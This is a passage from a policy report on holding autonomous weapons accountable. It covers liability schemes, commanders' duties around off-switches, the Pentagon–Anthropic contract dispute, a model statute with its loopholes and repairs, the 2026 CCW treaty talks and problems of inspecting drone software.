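| Existing law covers whoever deploys the weapon | Punishment for knowing misuse and, in some courts, for recklessness | Unforeseeable failures |
| Compensation without fault | Money for victims | Nobody to blame, and weak deterrence for rich states |
| An officer answerable in advance | A named person with a reason to refuse | Unfair punishment if the failure was unforeseeable |
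| Duties on states and liability for companies | Pressure on those who design and buy the weapons | States that stay out of the treaty, and companies beyond the reach of courts |

Together, no-fault compensation and a named responsible officer would give victims money and the army a reason to be careful, without anyone having to prove what a machine intended. Neither would help when evidence is missing, because a family would still have to prove whose drone carried out the attack.

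### Holding an off-switch and not using it

A working off-switch makes it harder for a commander to argue that nothing could have been done. Suppose drones hit a bus at 14:07 and the commander sees the images at 14:08. The link works and the drones would stop within two seconds of a command, but the commander waits, and they hit a second bus at 14:12. The switch doesn't affect the commander's responsibility for the first strike unless there were earlier warnings. For the second, investigators could establish from the log that the commander had four minutes in which one command could have prevented it.

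Commanders already have a duty to call off attacks on civilians, and Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that they must also prevent breaches by their forces and by others under their control. Criminal liability is less certain, and the second attack may again be a crime for which no one can be convicted. Prosecutors could argue that leaving the drones running after 14:08 was a deliberate decision to continue. A national court might accept that argument more readily than the ICC would, because national homicide laws often punish people who create a danger and then fail to remove it.

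A duty judge or a member of the legal panel can stop the drones but does not command them and cannot discipline anyone, so neither is a superior under Article 28. Unless a statute obliges them to act, they would probably face no criminal liability for failing to do so. If five people hold keys, each may assume that another will act.

Threatening every key holder with prison would be a mistake. A judge who could be imprisoned for failing to stop a massacre, but not for halting the drones by mistake, would halt them at every alert. If mistaken halts were punishable too, nobody would agree to hold a key. A better statute would name the holder on duty and require that person to look at every serious alert within, say, two minutes and record a decision with reasons. It would punish ignoring an alert or acting corruptly, but not an honest misjudgment.

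The rule for commanders should be stricter, because otherwise they could reduce their liability by having less control. A commander who launches drones without a working off-switch could later truthfully say that there was no way to stop them. The law should therefore judge the decision to launch, when the commander could still have fitted a switch, reduced the drones' operating area or kept them on the ground.

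## Writing the requirements into directives, contracts, statutes and treaties

A rule against launching drones without a working off-switch is only as strong as the document that contains it. A defence minister can issue the rule as a directive, a supplier can insist on it in a contract, a legislature can pass it as a statute, and states can agree on it in a treaty. In the United States these compare roughly as follows:

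| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The defense secretary or deputy, alone | Superiors within the department | Days to months |
| Contract | Both parties together; either may be able to end it | The supplier, by cutting off access or suing | Weeks to months |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Courts, prosecutors, and Congress through the budget | Months to years |
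| Treaty | Its parties, any of which can usually leave after giving notice | Other states, mostly by diplomatic pressure, and some national courts | Years to decades |

### What a minister can change alone

A directive suits technical details such as the type of radio receiver, the number of test trials and how long a permission to attack can last. The department can revise any of these within days if the enemy finds a way to jam the receiver. Officers who ignore the directive risk their careers, but a family whose relatives die in an attack usually cannot sue the army for breaking its own policy.

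The minister who signs a directive can also cancel it. When the experts met in Geneva in September 2026, the Pentagon was already rewriting Directive 3000.09, which contains its approval procedure for autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua article based on the Washington Post's investigation, that several of the directive's provisions, including reliance on human judgment, resemble those that American and Russian diplomats had just removed from the experts' text. The new version could drop them too without a vote in Congress.

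### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. Pentagon officials replied they had no plans for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. They asked only to use the model for lawful purposes, and said no company could dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

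On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage military systems. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law on emergency production, to make Anthropic remove its limits. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other by treating his company as a danger and its model as essential.

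Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force while it considered the case. Its judges gave more weight to the risk of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war than to one company's financial losses. Together, the two provisional rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies.

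The other laboratories accepted broader terms. xAI agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI made its agreement within hours of Trump's order and published part of the text. Under that text, OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Department policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids little that the Pentagon would otherwise allow.

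OpenAI points to two stronger protections. The contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, so the company believes a later, looser version would not loosen the contract. The models also run only on cloud servers, not inside weapons. That would keep them out of a drone whose communications are jammed, but a coordinating system at headquarters could still use them. According to press reports in April, Google's agreement states that its models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

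### Should a supplier set military policy?

The Pentagon has a strong argument against letting suppliers set their own conditions on how the military uses their products. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and the company that makes an army's radios does not decide whom the army may attack. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before an attack, and a company might cut off a system in the middle of a battle.

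The reply is that declining to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes the military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier, which it could find within a day. Manufacturers also routinely limit how their products are used. An engine maker doesn't set aviation policy by certifying an engine only up to a certain temperature. Amodei's February objection was mostly about a limit of this kind.

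This reply holds as long as the army can buy elsewhere. If only one company could build a good coordinating system, its conditions would in effect become military policy, even though nobody elected the company. The reply is also more convincing for conditions about reliability, which a developer understands, than for conditions that depend on who is a legitimate president.

A supplier can reasonably refuse a use, but the legislature should make the off-switch rule, because contracts are a poor place for it. Contracts are often secret, they expire, and a company that is losing business can drop the condition. If the government breaks the terms, a supplier that sues will usually get money at best. The supplier can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy it has handed over to run inside 5,000 drones.

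### What Congress has required so far

Recent American statutes on autonomous weapons mostly require reports. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days about changes to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to report waivers under the directive, so Congress should learn when the deputy secretary waives the senior review.

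These reports are useful to a legislator who already wants to act. But none of the provisions requires an off-switch, and a president who filed the reports on time could comply with all of them while sending drones against parliament.

Some members of Congress want further requirements. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, unless the secretary invoked an exception for extraordinary circumstances. ARI's five-second rule is another proposal. Sponsors usually try to attach such proposals to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. An off-switch rule therefore has a better chance in the fiscal 2027 act than in a separate bill, which might wait years for a vote.

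General laws on AI don't set these requirements for military systems, so a country that wants its weapons to have an off-switch will have to write that into a law about weapons. South Korea's framework act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI systems but exempts those developed solely for defence or national security. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. UNODA lists a side event at the September talks that compared the two laws and discussed what their approach to human control could offer the negotiators.

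### A ban on domestic use

Amodei sees no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He notes that the military already faces some limits at home, and he would ideally extend a ban on this use to law enforcement.

The main limit is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Violators face up to two years in prison. In September 2025 Judge Breyer found that the government had violated the act in Los Angeles, where troops had blocked traffic and controlled crowds, but an appeals court suspended his order.

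The act would do little to prevent an attack on the legislature by drones:

- It restricts the armed forces but not the police, the Coast Guard or federal agencies such as the border service, any of which could buy drones.
- It does not cover the National Guard while state governors command it.
- The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a rebellion, and presidents have wide discretion to decide what counts as one.
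- The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute, and it has almost never done so.

A domestic ban should therefore prohibit the weapon no matter who uses it, whether soldiers, police or contractors. Congress would have to state that the Insurrection Act creates no exception. A few states have already regulated armed police drones. In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on them, but not tear gas or Tasers.

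Police can send a machine that a person controls in situations where they might otherwise want an autonomous weapon, such as saving hostages. In 2016, the Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely operated robot. Police rarely face an enemy who jams their radios, so they would lose little by keeping a person in control.

The ban needs an exception for weapons that shoot down drones and missiles. Hegseth's September memo was meant to speed up counter-drone defences over American territory, and some of those defences will have to fire faster than a person can decide. The exception should cover only targets with nobody on board. It should also require the weapon to account for where the debris will fall, because a drone shot down over a stadium can still kill spectators. A second exception, for invasion, is harder to avoid, and it should depend on the duty judge's confirmation,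 as the looser off-switch rules for combat zones do.

### A model clause, and how to evade it

A legislature might begin with a single sentence:

> No public body may use an autonomous weapon unless the weapon stops attacking within two seconds of receiving a stop order from an overseer named in this act.

A government that disliked this rule could comply with its wording and still have weapons that nobody can stop:

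| Weak point | How a government could exploit it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Public body" | Hire a contractor to fly the drones | Cover anyone who acts for the state |
| "Autonomous weapon" | Call the drone semi-autonomous because an operator usually picks its targets | Define the weapon by what it is capable of doing |
| "Receiving" | Remove the antenna, so that no order ever arrives | Make permission to attack expire |
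| "Stops attacking" | Stop for one second and then resume | Require three signatures to restart |
| "An overseer named in this act" | Name only the president's staff, or let the president edit the list | Name the offices in the act and make any change require a new act |
| No test | Certify the switch without trying it | Require independent tests before any spending on deployment |
| No penalty | Ignore the clause | Create an offence and let states and service members sue |

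With the repairs, the clause becomes longer:

> 1. This act applies to any weapon that can attack a target no person has selected, and to any system that assigns targets to such weapons, whoever operates them for the state.
> 2. The weapon must lock its warhead and turn away within two seconds of receiving a signed stop order from any overseer named in the schedule. It may resume only when three of those overseers sign.
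> 3. The weapon may not begin an attack after its permission expires. A permission may last at most ten minutes inside the country and one hour elsewhere. Inside the country, each permission needs the signature of an overseer whom the executive can neither appoint nor dismiss.
> 4. Only an act of the legislature may change the schedule.
> 5. Nobody may deploy the weapon, or spend public money on deploying it, until independent testers have passed its software version. Deliberately launching a weapon in breach of this act is an offence.
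> 6. State governments and service members may ask a court to enforce this act.
> 7. Paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply to weapons that can attack only missiles and uncrewed aircraft.

No judge can sign the 144 permissions a day that the third paragraph requires, but the judge's signing device could renew them automatically until the judge tells it to stop. The judge would then be in the same position as an overseer with a stop command, except that the drones would also stop if someone destroyed the device.

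Some problems remain. A contractor could argue that a drone isn't "capable" of picking its own targets until someone installs the last file, so the testers should treat any drone with the necessary camera and computer as covered unless its design blocks such a file. An army that expects to lose contact for hours at the front will say that one hour is too short. A government could also secretly build drones that ignore the act, although hundreds of engineers, suppliers and auditors could notice, and the offence in the fifth paragraph would give them a reason to speak up.

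A majority in the legislature could repeal the act. But a president who wanted to send drones to lock legislators out would first have to persuade them, in public, to repeal it.

### What survived in the experts' text

States have been discussing a treaty under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the convention's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, early on 5 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair had proposed to "stop the clock", which let the session run past midnight but formally end on the 4th.

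The experts' text is not a treaty, but a list of elements that one might contain. The table compares it with the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator | Kept, with more emphasis on capability |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, probably as "control and human judgment" |
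| Chain of command | Responsible human command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | Chain of command in the draft of 3 September; human review of AI-selected targets deleted |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Kept, apparently as "must", but only as far as each state's existing duties go |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Not among the reported deletions |
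| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed by 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only |

Human Rights Watch counts ethics, design and development, and international law other than IHL among the losses from the text, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The near-final drafts included the chain of command and legal reviews, and nobody reports that they were removed on the last night. The deactivation clause probably survived too, since neither Human Rights Watch nor the reports on the Washington Post's investigation mention its removal, but this is weaker evidence than a published clause would be.

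Narrowing the text from international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) may matter most for an automated force used at home. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs when the state may use lethal force, so a text limited to IHL has little bearing on drones that a president sends against the legislature in peacetime. Even the December draft did not mention courts or legislatures. It required a responsible chain of command, but a president whose term has expired would claim to head it.

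In January, Human Rights Watch regretted in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the December draft had dropped the call for states to keep the weapons' effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Yet the Washington Post dated the removal of "predictable" and "reliable" to the final day in September. Some of this wording must have returned in the meantime. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September.

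IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the last-day changes also covered the human review of targets. According to Tan, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with their edits. The two governments were entitled to argue for changes, but a small country with three diplomats can't properly check a legal text that 20 lawyers are rewriting overnight.

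The new word order in "control and human judgment" grammatically allows a machine to do the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted this one because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control.

The chair also recorded the experts' understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Their understanding of what counts as a person's choice of target is close to the American rule on a "specific target group" and leaves the same doubt about tanks that scatter.

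Turkey joined the consensus with several reservations. Its delegate said that the text creates no new obligations, and that "must" binds each state only to duties it already has. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews reflects a customary duty. It also denied that human control means constant direct control, and it did not want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty. Several of these points are reasonable readings of a text that was never meant to be binding, but together they would let Turkey carry on much as before.

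### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules when the experts finished, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That majority of 55 per cent could not overcome the consensus rule, which *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) describes as letting individual great powers block decisions.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate changed during the conference in Geneva. He favours a treaty, but his account gives the wording at each stage:

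| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

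Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. During their two-year mandate, the experts are also to recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

The positions were more varied than a dispute between two powers and everyone else:

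- Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to a binding treaty, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.
- South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian.
- More than 100 states wanted new law. Ukraine and China were among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish it within a year.
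- The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for binding rules, including a partial ban.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, called the agreement empty.

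Nakamitsu has a point, because before November the experts had no mandate to produce an instrument. But the same states can veto the next step, and the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The parties finished them but could not agree to negotiate.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, said that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty could be much stricter, because states that opposed it would not have to sign. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. States that join can also withdraw when they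 feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 for fear of a Russian attack.

### Checking another state's software

If states did agree that a person must approve every attack on people, each would want to know whether the others complied. New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed American and Russian inspectors to count the warheads on each other's missiles. Inspecting drones would be less reliable because, unlike adding a warhead to a missile, making a drone autonomous may take only a software update. A state could show inspectors 10,000 drones that all wait for an operator, then change their software the night after the inspectors leave.

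Inspectors could ask to read the code. States would resist, because the code reveals which targets the software fails to recognise, and Turkey has already said that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. Reading the code might not help much anyway, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Inspectors could instead compare the code's hash with that of an approved version. A match would prove that the drone carried the approved software on the day of the inspection, but not on the day of an attack.

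Sampling works badly when each inspection is unreliable. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 drones have a hidden autonomous mode and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they always recognise the mode, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such drone. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 26 per cent.

It is also difficult to decide whether a treaty should restrict what a weapon can do or only how armies use it. If it restricts capability, as the experts' definition would suggest, inspectors need not guess at anyone's intentions. But drones like the Altius would break the rule even if an operator approved every attack, and their owners would refuse to sign. More states might sign a treaty that restricts only use, but an inspector in a warehouse would have nothing to check. The main evidence would then be wreckage and logs, and in Zaporizhzhia even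 intact drones left doubt about who had chosen the target.

It is easier to verify that a weapon has an off-switch than that it lacks autonomy. Inspectors could pick 30 drones at random, check that each has a receiver and a separate circuit that locks the warhead, and watch the state stop them in flight. The state would not have to reveal its targeting code. It could still remove the circuits later, but reopening 10,000 drones takes much more work than sending them a software update, and an enemy that captured one would find the circuit missing.

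A treaty can be worth having even if nobody can verify it, though some states will say otherwise. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and no army is known to use such lasers as a regular weapon. But armies had little need for those lasers, whereas a drone that keeps fighting when the enemy jams its radio can win a battle, so armies would be much more tempted to cheat on a treaty on autonomous weapons.
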